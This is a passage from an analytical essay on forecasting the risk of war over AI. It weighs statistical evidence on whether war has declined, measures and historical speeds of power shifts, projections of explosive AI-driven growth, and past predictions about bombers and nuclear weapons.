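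Conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average. If they occur at random, the chance of a gap of at least sixty years is about 52%, so the lack of such a conflict in the sixty years before 2015 is unremarkable. Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the timing of large conflicts since 1500. They also calculated that the true average size of a large conflict is probably much higher than the recorded average, because the tail is so heavy that even two thousand years of wars may not include the worst possible war.

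The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached the bleakest conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019), using the Correlates of War data. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the median rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, excluding the jumps during the world wars, and then fell by more than half. *Is War Less Deadly?* explains that Braumoeller found no sign that wars had become less deadly, in either total deaths or deaths relative to population.

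In the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), Braumoeller estimates that a century with 50 wars has about a 13% chance of including one that kills more than 1% of the world's population in battle, or at least 70 million people. Clauset's best-fit curve implies a fairly similar chance, about 19%, of a war with 70 million battle deaths. Braumoeller argues that wars can grow this large because leaders hate to lose. Each decision to send more troops can look reasonable and even reversible, but a series of them can turn a small war into a catastrophe that nobody intended.

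He does think international orders, such as the Western liberal one, help keep the peace among their members but make war more likely between rival orders. If that is right, a split between an American and a Chinese bloc over AI could make each bloc more peaceful internally but the world more dangerous.

### Tests that find a decline

Failing to detect a change does not prove that nothing changed. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) searched the same 95 wars for a change point, a date at which the distribution of battle deaths shifted. Its method uses wars of every size, while a test confined to the largest wars relies on very few cases. It found that a change probably did occur, most likely in 1950.

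Nygård told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that wars after the Korean War had killed a quarter as many people as wars before it. Hjort added that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* describes an earlier analysis by the same group that put the break in 1965. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and MacKay, 2020) also identified 1950, along with 1910 and possibly the 1830s, 1930s and 1990s. With so many candidate dates, the evidence that something changed is stronger than the evidence for any particular date, and therefore for any particular cause.

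Spagat and colleagues changed both the data and the method. They used Project Mars, a dataset of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011 that each killed about 500 soldiers or more. From 1800 to 1950, an average of 1.34 wars began each year. At that rate, 82 should have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few wars would be less than 1 in 10,000.

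The evidence for a decline weakens as the wars get larger. Among wars that killed more than the median of 4,178 soldiers, about 40 would have begun after 1950 if there had been no decline, but 28 did. A shortfall that large would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Spagat and colleagues found no good evidence of a decline in the largest quarter of wars, but they point out that their test could easily miss one. Even for wars above the median, it would detect a real 30% drop less than half the time. The test's weakness is a fair defense of the decline thesis, but the largest quarter includes the wars that matter most to anyone worried about a clash between the United States and China.

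They also offer a historical reason for choosing 1950. In the Korean War, first the communist side and then the American side tried to conquer the whole peninsula, and both attempts ended in disaster. The superpowers learned that a war could stay limited and that trying to overturn the status quo by force was very risky. This is plausible, although the war also set off an arms race.

### Why the tests disagree

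Some of the disagreement is about whether to divide war deaths by world population. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, found no decline in the absolute size of wars but a likely decline from 1947 after adjusting for population. Spagat and colleagues compare the adjusted figure to a murder rate, which is useful alongside the total number of murders. In 2018 India had over 12 times as many murders as El Salvador but less than a sixteenth of its murder rate. Clauset objects that dividing by world population amounts to assuming that a war in Yemen should become more violent if Canada's population doubles. World population has grown so much that wars of constant size will nearly always appear to shrink when deaths are divided by it.

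Both sides have a point because they are answering different questions. Deaths per head show a person's risk of dying in war in a given period, while absolute deaths show how large a war the world's states can fight, which is more relevant to the risk of a catastrophe.

The choice of wars matters just as much. The Correlates of War list of wars between states leaves out any early war in which Britain or France did not recognize both sides as states. As a result, it has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and China appears to be at peace until 1884, decades after the Opium Wars. It also omits the American, Russian, Spanish and Chinese civil wars, which Project Mars includes. The nineteenth century had fewer battle deaths per head each year than the period after 1950 on the Correlates of War list, but more than twice as many in Project Mars. Researchers who use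 the Correlates of War list are therefore likely to see less of a decline.

Counting only soldiers killed in battle can also greatly understate a war's toll. Project Mars records about 100,000 battle deaths in China's Taiping rebellion, which probably killed tens of millions of people. Better military medicine saves more of the wounded, so battle deaths can fall even if the fighting is just as fierce. Spagat and colleagues reply that this helps to explain the decline in deaths without making it any less real. They are right about deaths, but if a forecaster wants to know how often governments choose to fight, a decline caused by better medicine is not evidence that they do so less often.

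The date of the break matters too. The Korean War, which killed more than half a million soldiers, counts as evidence against the peace if the peace begins in 1945, but falls in the earlier violent period if the peace begins after 1950.

According to a PRIO review of Braumoeller's book, the case that states did not steadily start fewer conflicts after 1816 is rather convincing, but the case that war sizes never changed is weak. Wars between states probably became less common or less deadly after about 1950, but nobody has shown that the largest wars became less likely.

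### Recent wars and models that forecast them

In July 2020 Reiter noted that the world had gone 17 years without a war between states, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine, the longest such break since before Napoleon. Clauset's average of one new war every 1.91 years implies about nine in that time. Reiter suggested that the peace Pinker described might simply have begun later than Pinker claimed. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine 19 months later.

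The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026) counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Thirteen conflicts were wars, meaning they caused at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year. Organized violence killed about 244,600 people, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses Uppsala's data but puts the total above 255,000.

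These numbers make it harder to treat the lull before 2022 as the normal state of the world, but they do not refute the decline thesis. Uppsala's list includes conflicts with as few as 25 deaths a year, so most of the eight would be too small to be included in the datasets used for the long-run tests. In March 2023, Spagat and colleagues cautiously predicted that the next few decades would resemble 1951–2011 more than 1800–1950, and they could still be right.

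Statistical models can also forecast particular conflicts over shorter periods. VIEWS, a conflict forecasting project run from Uppsala and Oslo, has organized competitions between such models. A no-change baseline is hard to beat because a country with heavy fighting this month will probably have heavy fighting next month. The first competition therefore had entrants predict the change in deaths, so a model could beat the baseline only by correctly predicting an escalation or a decline.

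The organizers' report, *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* (Vesco), concludes that complex models, and especially combinations of them, are probably detecting a real signal, though it is hard to tell what the signal consists of. A model can detect a real signal and still score worse than the baseline. Suppose it predicts 500 extra deaths in each of five countries, and the increase happens in only one. Its squared error is four times that of a rule that predicts no change anywhere. Had it predicted 100 extra deaths in each country, its squared error would have been 20% lower than the rule's. Good forecasts of escalation will therefore often predict smaller increases than the ones that occur.

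The next competition addressed this by requiring a range of possible outcomes and scoring how well each model represented its uncertainty. According to PRIO, 13 teams entered 23 models, which forecast deaths from July 2024 to June 2025. Such models learn from thousands of monthly observations, mostly of civil wars. No comparable set of cases exists for wars between nuclear powers, so success in these competitions would be weak evidence that a model can estimate the chance of a war over AI.

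### What decades of peace imply for AI forecasts

The absence of a third world war is weak evidence for a theory of peace. Suppose theory A is that democracy and trade have made a war on the scale of the Second World War impossible, and theory B is that such wars still occur at Clauset's average of one every 161 years. Under B, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without such a war is about 60%. Someone who initially considered the two theories equally likely should now give A a probability of about 62%. No other rival to B could gain more from the absence of such a war, because A already gives that outcome a probability of 100%.

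The absence of a great war also doesn't show which theory of peace is right. Trade, democracy, nuclear deterrence and American military dominance would all have made such a war less likely, and all were present for much of the period. These theories have different implications for AI. If trade kept the peace, export controls on chips could be dangerous. If deterrence did, the main worry is AI that could find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons. To choose between these explanations, forecasters need evidence about how governments made decisions.

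A long record of past wars cannot rule out that a new technology will change the process that produces them. The record already covers railways, machine guns, aircraft and nuclear weapons, and Clauset still found the pattern of wars consistent with an unchanging process, which he calls a profound mystery. This is a modest reason to doubt that any new technology, including AI, will transform the risk of war. It is only modest because tests that can miss a 30% drop in the number of wars could also have missed a substantial effect of aircraft or nuclear weapons.

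A technology might also change the worst case without affecting ordinary wars. Cirillo and Taleb note that no conflict in their data killed more than 19% of the world's population, but that humanity now has the means to kill everyone. The charity evaluator GiveWell similarly argues that everyday life has become more peaceful, while the greatest possible damage from global risks, including AI, seems to have grown.

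If AI did raise the risk, the increase would take a long time to detect. If it doubled the yearly chance of a war on the scale of the Second World War from 1 in 161 to 2 in 161, the chance of twenty years without one would fall only from 88% to 78%. Twenty years without such a war after the arrival of AGI would therefore be likely either way.

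## How fast national power has shifted and how fast AI might shift it

Many forecasts of war over AI start from a power shift, meaning a change in states' relative capabilities. IR scholars have studied power shifts for decades, but mostly slow ones. Some projections of AI-driven growth imply that one country could overtake another in a few years. Theories that fit slow shifts may not apply to one that fast.

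### Measuring power

Statistical studies of war most often use the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* provides a score for every state in every year from 1816 to 2022. It has six components: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. Researchers work out a country's share of the world total for each one and take the average:

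CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

Each component has the same weight, so a country with 30% of the world's steel and 6% of every other component scores 10%. This also means that one wrong value can greatly distort a country's score. An earlier version of the data listed Russia's armed forces in 2000 as 15.2 million people instead of about one million. Correcting that typo, one value out of 72,000, cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

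The index has no component for technology. If AI doubled a country's output, its score would hardly change unless the country also used more energy or spent more on its military. There is no accepted alternative. *AI and International Security* (Laird 2026), a summary of a paper by OpenAI researchers, notes that governments have no established measure of national computing capacity comparable to their counts of nuclear stockpiles.

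Many scholars use a country's share of world output instead. They must choose between measuring output at market exchange rates, which show what a country can buy abroad, and at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices at home and so makes poorer countries look larger.

In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley argues that gross figures of either kind are misleading because they count a country's assets but not its liabilities. A billion people produce a great deal, but the country also has to feed, police and defend them. It can use only what is left over against a rival. Good data on these costs rarely go back far, so Beckley multiplies a country's output by its output per head as a rough measure of what is left.

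The measures disagree badly about the United States and China in 2007.

| Measure | Leader | Approximate lead |
|---|---|---|
| CINC | China | 1.4 to 1 |
| Output at purchasing power | United States | 1.6 to 1 |
| Output at market exchange rates | United States | 4 to 1 |
| Output × output per head, at market rates | United States | 73 to 1 |

China scored higher than the United States on CINC because it had over four times as many people and made more than a third of the world's steel. I doubt anyone in 2007 believed that China was already the stronger country, but the 73-to-1 American lead on Beckley's shortcut, GDP multiplied by GDP per capita, is also hard to believe. At market exchange rates, the same shortcut ranks Norway above India.

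AI could widen the disagreement. If a country's output doubles while its population stays the same, its score on Beckley's shortcut quadruples, but its CINC score may barely change. Two scholars using different measures could therefore disagree about whether an AI boom had shifted power at all.

### Speeds in the past

If two economies grow at steady rates g₁ and g₂, the ratio of the first to the second after t years is

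R(t) = R(0) × e^((g₁ − g₂)t),

and it doubles in ln 2 / (g₁ − g₂) years. With a growth gap of 6 percentage points, that is 0.693 / 0.06, or 11.6 years. With a gap of 30 points, it is 2.3 years. A country half the size of its rival would draw level in that time.

How fast economic power shifts between countries depends only on the difference in their growth rates. If AI raised growth to 30% a year in both the United States and China, the world would change enormously, but the ratio between their economies would stay the same.

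The table applies the formula to four well-known cases. It uses the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of total output, except in the second row, which uses Paul Bairoch's estimates of manufacturing, and the last, which uses World Bank figures at market exchange rates. I calculated the gaps and doubling times from unrounded figures.

| Shift | Ratio at start | Ratio at end | Growth gap (points a year) | Years for ratio to double |
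|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany to Britain, 1870–1913 | 72% | 106% | 0.9 | 78 |
| Germany to Britain, manufacturing, 1880–1913 | 37% | 109% | 3.3 | 21 |
| Japan to China, 1870–1913 | 13% | 30% | 1.9 | 37 |
| Soviet Union to United States, 1928–1937 | 29% | 48% | 5.5 | 13 |
| China to United States, 1978–2021 | 6% | 76% | 5.8 | 12 |

Germany gained on Britain nearly four times as fast in manufacturing as in total output. The balance shifted even faster in steel. Germany made 6.3 million tons to Britain's 5.0 million in 1900, and 17.6 million to Britain's 7.7 million in 1913. A British official concerned with guns and battleships therefore had reason to see a much faster shift than an economist looking at total output would.

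After the Meiji government took power in 1868, Japan's military power grew faster than its economy. The government built a modern army, navy and tax system within a generation and defeated China in 1895, although Japan's economy in 1890 was only about a fifth the size of China's. Beckley's shortcut for estimating power, which multiplies GDP by GDP per capita, narrows China's lead to 2.7 to 1 but still puts China ahead. A government's ability to turn wealth into military force can change faster than the wealth itself, and this would presumably be true of AI as well.

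The Soviet Union achieved its 5.5-point gap in the 1930s partly by holding down consumption to pay for factories and seizing grain from peasants, and millions of people starved. Even so, much of the gap came from the Great Depression, which left American output in 1937 only slightly above its 1928 level.

China's rise after 1978 lasted far longer but was uneven. At market exchange rates, China's economy was still about 6% of the size of America's in 1990, because its currency had fallen while its output grew. China's economy peaked relative to America's in 2021, then slipped to about 64% of its size by 2024.

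States have also lost power suddenly through military defeat or political collapse. France fell in six weeks in 1940, and the Soviet Union broke apart within months in 1991. But no great power has yet doubled its economy relative to another's in two or three years of peacetime growth.

### Why power transition theory needs decades

A. F. K. Organski introduced power transition theory in 1958. He described world politics as a pyramid, with a dominant state at the top that has shaped the rules to suit itself. Most strong states accept those rules. War becomes a danger when a state that dislikes them catches up with the leader. A much weaker challenger won't start a war it would lose, but a challenger of about equal strength might win. The theory therefore contradicts the older idea that an even balance of power keeps the peace.

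Organski traced national power to population, economic productivity and the government's ability to draw on both. These usually change slowly. A country that industrializes goes from weak to strong over a generation or more, and the leading country, which industrialized earlier, can do little to stop its rise.

In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory on the strongest states between 1860 and 1975, using national output and periods of roughly twenty years. They found that these states went to war only when one was overtaking another, which happened in ten cases, half of which ended in war. The pattern is striking, but the sample is small, and some of the pairs fought in the same world war, so they don't count as separate tests. Geller's *Power Transition and Conflict Initiation* (1992) found that, among the strongest states, who started a conflict depended on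 differences in growth as well as on the existing balance.

A three-year shift would not be visible within one of those twenty-year periods. It would also pass quickly through the dangerous stage, when the two states are roughly equal. Power transition theorists usually treat states as equals when the challenger has between 80% and 120% of the leader's power. Going from 80% to 120% takes ln(1.5) / gap years, where the gap is the difference between the two states' annual growth rates. That is about 45 years at Germany's pace before 1914, 7 years at China's average pace since 1978, and 16 months with a gap of 30 percentage points.

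A fast shift in power could be safer because rivals would spend less time near equality. If each year near equality carries a 2% risk of war, the total risk is about 60% over 45 years but less than 3% over 16 months. This comparison assumes the yearly risk is the same however fast the shift happens, which is wrong if speed itself frightens governments.

The bargaining models of James Fearon and Robert Powell explain why it might. A declining state would often accept a deal today, but it can't trust the rising state to honor the deal once the rising state is stronger. Simplified, the declining state has reason to attack now if

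(p − q) × V > C + S.

Here p is the declining state's chance of winning a war this year, q is its chance next year, V is the value of what the war would settle, C is the cost of fighting, and S is the most that its rival can concede in the meantime. Suppose V is 100, C + S is 10, and the declining state's chance of winning will fall steadily from 70% to 30%. If the fall takes thirty years, waiting one year reduces the state's expected winnings by only 1.3, and next year it can still bargain from almost the same position. If the same fall takes three years, waiting one year reduces its expected winnings by 13.3, which is more than C + S, so attacking looks better.

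Nuclear weapons change the result by making C very large. If C were 200, no shift could satisfy the inequality, because the declining state could lose at most 70 by waiting. A fast shift would then cause a preventive war only if the declining state expected to escape most of the retaliation or valued its survival at far more than 100.

Laird reports that the OpenAI paper makes a similar distinction. If the benefits of AI come gradually, a country that is behind loses more by going to war than by staying somewhat behind. If AI instead gives its rival a sudden and decisive advantage, the country has to choose between attacking soon and accepting permanent inferiority.

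In 1992, Kim and Morrow doubted that power transitions cause great wars. If both sides can see a shift coming, the rising state should press for changes and the declining state should grant them, so grievances never build up. In their account, great wars begin as small ones and spread when other powers join in, without any state choosing a great war. The First World War, for example, started with Austria's attack on Serbia. A transition may still set off the initial small war.

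This argument is persuasive for slow shifts, but a shift that takes two or three years might leave very little time to negotiate concessions. The UN conference that wrote the modern law of the sea took nine years, from 1973 to 1982.

The models also imply that the rising state should wait, since its position improves every year. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that Germany and Japan were weak, rising states when they went to war in the Second World War. So it would be unwise to watch only the declining state.

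Which country is falling behind may still matter. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) found that declining authoritarian leaders had preferred preventive war, while no democracy had ever started one against a rising challenger. That finding was reassuring during China's long rise, because the declining power was a democracy. It would no longer be reassuring if AI let the United States pull ahead, because the declining power would then be authoritarian.

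### Projections of explosive growth

Rendall and colleagues quote the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, who write that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" if developers keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down. They argue that the research effort AI can supply is growing far faster than the number of human researchers, so once AI can do most research, total research effort will grow as fast as AI's does.

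Technological progress can be roughly converted into economic growth, though the two are not the same. With continuous compounding, a century of growth at 2% a year multiplies output by about 7.4. Achieving the same increase in ten years requires growth of 20% a year. If one country managed this while its rival stayed at 2%, the ratio of its output to its rival's would double in just under four years.

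Other projections are faster. In a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson considered it plausible that explosive growth, which he defined as world output rising by at least 30% a year, would occur this century. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also considered it plausible if AI can substitute broadly for human labor, though they thought high confidence was unwarranted. According to Laird, OpenAI's paper cites modeling in which AGI doubles global productivity in three years (about 23% a year) if it needs only 2,500 times the computing used in today's largest training runs.

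The main mechanism is simple. In an ordinary economy, building more machines eventually brings diminishing returns because there aren't enough workers to use them. If AI and robots can do the work, a society can build workers too, and growth becomes

g = s × a − d,

where s is the share of output that people reinvest, a is the yearly output from each dollar of machines and d is the share of machines that wears out. With s at 25%, a at one-third and d at 5%, growth is only about 3%. Replacing workers is therefore not enough by itself. Reaching 30% would take something like s at 50% and a at 0.7, so machines would have to become about twice as productive and people would have to save twice as much. Supporters expect AI research to deliver the first, because each discovery makes machines more productive and so pays for more research.

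Conventional forecasts are far lower. RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important as What* (2025) cites a 2018 McKinsey estimate that AI could add about 16% to world output by 2030, or a little over one percentage point of growth a year.

### Bottlenecks, slow adoption and copying

A simple formula shows the force of the sceptics' point about procurement and production. Suppose a share b of the work stays at its old speed and AI makes the rest k times faster. The whole job speeds up by

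1 / (b + (1 − b)/k).

If half the work stays at the old speed, even speeding up the other half a hundredfold makes the whole job only about twice as fast. Fitting a century's work into a decade requires a tenfold speed-up overall, which is impossible if more than 10% of the work stays at the old speed. Clinical trials, shipbuilding and planning permission could easily add up to more than that.

The reply is that b isn't fixed, because when one step slows the whole process, people have a strong reason to automate it, simplify it or do without it. This makes the objection a stronger argument against a sudden jump than against very fast growth later. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine counterarguments, including bottlenecks and regulation, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive.

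A technology also has to spread before it adds much to national power. Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882, but electricity didn't greatly raise productivity in American factories until the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around electric motors. Laird quotes Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, who makes the point that a military that can't absorb AI won't benefit from it, however much is available.

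Military examples give reasons to expect both slower and faster shifts in power. Laird describes a scenario in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster, so that by 2040 the science reaches a point nobody expected before the end of the century. The United States would still be commissioning new submarines that it expects to use into the 2080s. Slow procurement would delay whoever wanted to build the new sensors, but it would also leave the other side with submarines it could no longer hide.

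RAND adds that AI needs enormous infrastructure, investment and skilled people, which the existing superpowers already have. It sees little chance of smaller countries using AI to overtake them. Models have improved greatly since RAND wrote this in April 2025, but they still need data centers. If RAND is right, AI may widen the gap between the two leading countries and everyone else, but change the gap between those two much less.

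Copying could limit that second gap further. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any lead short-lived. Suppose both economies grow at rate g, but the follower is always L years behind. The lag then multiplies the leader's size relative to the follower by a constant e^(gL). With growth of 30% a year, a six-month lag raises the leader's relative size by only 16%, while a two-year lag raises it by 82%.

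A country's lead in AI may be larger than the gap in model quality suggests, because even a stolen or imitated model needs chips to run on. China's best open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones, but a country with a tenth of its rival's computing power could get far less work out of an equally good model.

### The evidence in late 2026

So far, AI has had little effect on the size of the American economy. In "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centers has raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. If AI raised annual growth by 30 percentage points, it would add 0.6% to output in about a week. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

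That is strong evidence that explosive growth has not begun, but weaker evidence about whether it will. The projections assume AI that can replace most human labor, and the models predict little before then. Spending on data centers is also a poor guide to what they will eventually produce.

Progress in AI research might give an earlier warning. Decrypt reported in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organizational investment.

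"Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (The News International, November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, was a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains.

Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. Things may also have changed during the autumn, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking imprecisely. The October report deserves more weight because it describes measurements, although they are the company's own. Even a clear acceleration inside a laboratory would not show that factories and armies were about to speed up at the same rate.

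### Theories in a three-year shift

A country whose economy is half the size of its rival's must grow 2.3 percentage points a year faster to catch up in thirty years, or 23 points faster to catch up in three. No great power on record has outgrown another by close to 23 points a year in peacetime, so forecasters have to ask which theories depend on power shifting at the slower speed.

The bargaining models depend least on power shifting slowly, because their formula already includes the speed of the shift. A faster shift makes the problem of trust worse, but the models would remain useful in a three-year shift as long as governments could make reasonable guesses about p, q and C.

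Realism's security dilemma would also still apply, since governments can frighten one another however fast power shifts. Realists expect threatened states to restore the balance by building up their own strength or finding allies, but that remedy might not work in a fast shift. A chip factory takes years to build. Alliances can form much more quickly. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and Britain signed an agreement with the Soviets three weeks later. In a fast shift, realists should therefore expect frantic diplomacy, and perhaps sabotage, more than a long arms build-up.

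Liberal theories would be less reliable. Trade and institutions restrain governments that expect to need each other later, but a government that expects to be dominant in three years may not expect to need the others. Existing hotlines and inspection arrangements would still work, but governments would have little time to create new ones.

Constructivists can point to the late 1980s, when Soviet and American leaders stopped treating each other as enemies within a few years. Beliefs can therefore change as fast as the shift in power would require. But that change depended on leaders who wanted it, and a government that saw its rival pulling away by 23 points a year might become more hostile just as quickly.

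A rapid AI-driven shift in power would make power transition theory the least useful of these theories. Its evidence comes from periods of about twenty years, and its account of growth rests on population and industrialization. Even for slow shifts, it is little help in predicting timing. It does not explain why relations between Washington and Beijing were fairly stable in the 1990s and 2000s, when China was growing quickly, and worsened in the 2010s as that growth slowed. A forecaster could still use the theory to consider whether the rising state is satisfied with the existing order, but would have no grounds for applying its finding that about half of past transitions led to war to a shift that took three years.

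## Past predictions about revolutionary weapons

AI could shift power quickly through economic growth or by producing weapons that make a rival's forces useless. Some forecasts of war over AI assume that it will produce such weapons. People made similar predictions about bombers, nuclear weapons, precision weapons and drones, and enough time has passed to compare those predictions with events.

### Air power

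The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that bombers could end a war before armies had time to mobilize. He thought the sky was too big to defend, so each side's best protection was to destroy the other's aircraft on the ground. The winner's bombers could then hit cities with explosives, firebombs and poison gas until terrified civilians forced their government to make peace. Many leaders came to agree that nothing could stop such an attack. The British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through."

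In 1937 British planners put numbers on this fear. They expected Germany to drop 600 tons of bombs a day for 60 days, and each ton to kill or injure 50 people:

600 × 60 × 50 = 1,800,000 casualties.

Before the Second World War, British planners expected about a third of bombing casualties to die. The Blitz of 1940–41 lasted eight months and killed about 43,000 civilians. The planners had taken their casualty rate from a few German raids in the First World War, when London had hardly prepared for bombing.

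Bombers did eventually destroy whole cities, and Allied raids killed several hundred thousand German civilians. But German arms production roughly tripled between early 1942 and mid-1944, partly because managers moved work to scattered sites. Germany surrendered only after Allied armies had overrun it. Civilians who wanted peace had no safe way to demand it, like the people in Kuran's model of hidden discontent. Radar also let defenders find incoming bombers, though Douhet had thought the sky was too big to guard.

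Douhet's defenders can argue that his forecast never had a full test, because nobody dropped poison gas on European cities. The Netherlands did surrender within a day of the bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, though its army was already losing. Japan surrendered in 1945 before anyone invaded its main islands, but by then it had lost most of its navy and the Soviet Union had just attacked it. *How Dangerous?* (Gavin 2020) points out that nobody knows even now whether the atomic bombs caused the surrender.

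A recent campaign also gives reason to doubt that air power alone can settle a war. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) reports more than 13,000 American strikes on Iran in a 39-day conflict that began on February 28, 2026. The Iranian government was still in place in June. A Hoover Institution essay (2026) stresses that American air power nevertheless did serious damage to Iran's arsenal. Douhet's predictions were similarly more accurate about what bombers could destroy than about how governments would respond.

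### Countries that never built the bomb

On March 21, 1963, President John F. Kennedy said that "unless we are successful" there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, up from four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1970, five countries had tested a bomb, and Israel had probably built one in secret. India's test in 1974 brought the total to seven, and it is now nine.

Kennedy was right that many industrial countries were becoming able to build nuclear weapons, but he overestimated how many would do so, since most chose not to. Waltz made a similar mistake about Germany and Japan thirty years later.

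However, Kennedy's warning was conditional, and American policy changed. According to Gavin, most American officials in the early 1960s thought they could do little to stop the bomb from spreading. Secretary of State Dean Rusk suggested giving nuclear weapons to friendly countries such as India and Japan. After China's first test in October 1964, President Johnson set up a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former Pentagon official, which recommended using every policy short of preventive attack to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Johnson took up the idea, which led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In the 1970s the United States put heavy pressure on Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan.

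A warning can therefore look wrong because it led governments to prevent what it predicted. Anyone whose prediction fails can claim this, so the defense needs evidence about particular countries. It is plausible for South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on American protection. But Kennedy's lower estimate of the number of nuclear-armed countries in 1975 was eight too high, so for the defense to hold, American policy must also have stopped at least six others.

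Gavin lists other nuclear fears that did not come true. By 1947 many people considered a third world war almost inevitable, and leading experts later thought it nearly certain that terrorists would set off a nuclear weapon in the United States.

### The nuclear revolution

In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Robert Jervis asked how countries should behave once they have the bomb. He argued that nobody can win a war against a country that can still retaliate after the worst possible attack. The number of warheads with which it could retaliate is

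R = N × s × d.

After an enemy's first strike, a country could hit N × s × d targets, where N is the number of warheads it owns, s is the share that would survive the strike, and d is the share of those survivors that would reach their targets. With 1,000 warheads, s at 10% and d at 50%, it could still destroy 50 cities. If that is enough to deter anyone, a second thousand warheads would add nothing useful. A rival with twice as many would also gain nothing from its lead, as long as s stayed the same. Secure retaliation should therefore end the race for nuclear superiority.

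*Book Review Roundtable*, introduced by Gavin, reassesses Jervis's book thirty years later. In one of its essays, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald quotes Jervis's list of what should follow if the theory is right: peace between the superpowers, few crises, little eagerness to press an advantage to the limit, a status quo that is fairly easy to maintain, and political outcomes that don't depend closely on the military balance. She finds that the most important prediction held, since the superpowers never went to war with each other and nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. But governments kept competing, seeking missile defenses and nuclear superiority and planning for limited nuclear wars.

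Two books published in 2020 try to explain why. According to d'Ambruoso's summary in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution!*, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* that the stalemate was never as secure as Jervis believed. They doubt that s in the formula stays the same. If better sensors and more accurate missiles cut s from 10% to 1%, a country with 1,000 warheads could retaliate with only five, and would need 10,000 to get back to 50. That country would then have reason to keep building weapons and hiding them better, as the Soviet Union did, and its rival would have reason to keep looking for ways to destroy them, as the United States did.

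Brendan Green's *The Revolution That Failed* uses declassified documents to study American nuclear policy from 1969 to 1979. In a *Book Review Roundtable*, Mahnken explains that officials worried that their own forces might not survive an attack and took seriously the idea that Soviet leaders thought a nuclear war could be won. Even Jimmy Carter, who became president wanting to rely less on nuclear weapons, ended up competing with the Soviets. Arms control was part of the competition. American negotiators tried to limit the number of weapons, where they feared the Soviets would do better, but not improvements in quality, where the United States was ahead.

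Scott Sagan, another contributor to that roundtable, thinks Green exaggerates how much control civilian leaders had. A 1974 directive required the military to prepare options that would spare Soviet cities. But the planners defined "city" in a way that meant those cities would have been obliterated even if the president had ordered them spared. If military organizations drove much of the competition, Jervis could have been right about the logic of nuclear weapons but wrong to expect governments to follow it.

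But Jervis did not really expect this. He complained in the same book that American planners were applying old ideas about war to a weapon that had made those ideas useless. His argument against seeking superiority was largely advice, so it is unfair to count every new missile as evidence of a failed prediction. His expectation that crises would be rare is easier to test, and d'Ambruoso, who defends the theory, concedes that there have been more crises than it predicted.

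Jervis also argues that fear of losing control has kept nuclear crises from getting out of control. That may be right, but luck in a few crises would have produced the same record. Gavin says declassified documents show that Cold War crises were often much more dangerous than scholars had thought. The absence of nuclear war therefore bears out Jervis's forecast, but it is weaker evidence for his explanation.

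### The revolution in military affairs

In the 1970s and 1980s, Soviet military theorists predicted that networks of sensors and precision weapons would transform conventional war. American strategists developed the idea, and in the early 1990s the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment concluded that a "revolution in military affairs" was probably beginning, according to *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* (Issues in Science and Technology). The easy American victory over Iraq in 1991 seemed to confirm this. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, former Ukrainian defense minister Zagorodnyuk (2026) describes the central promise as replacing older weapons with far fewer smart, connected ones.

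Enthusiasts often cited Moore's law, under which computing power doubles about every two years, and claimed that other military technologies were starting to improve at a similar pace. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution doubted this. In a 2000 book, he forecast how far 29 technologies would advance by 2020. *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon, 2018) assesses those forecasts.

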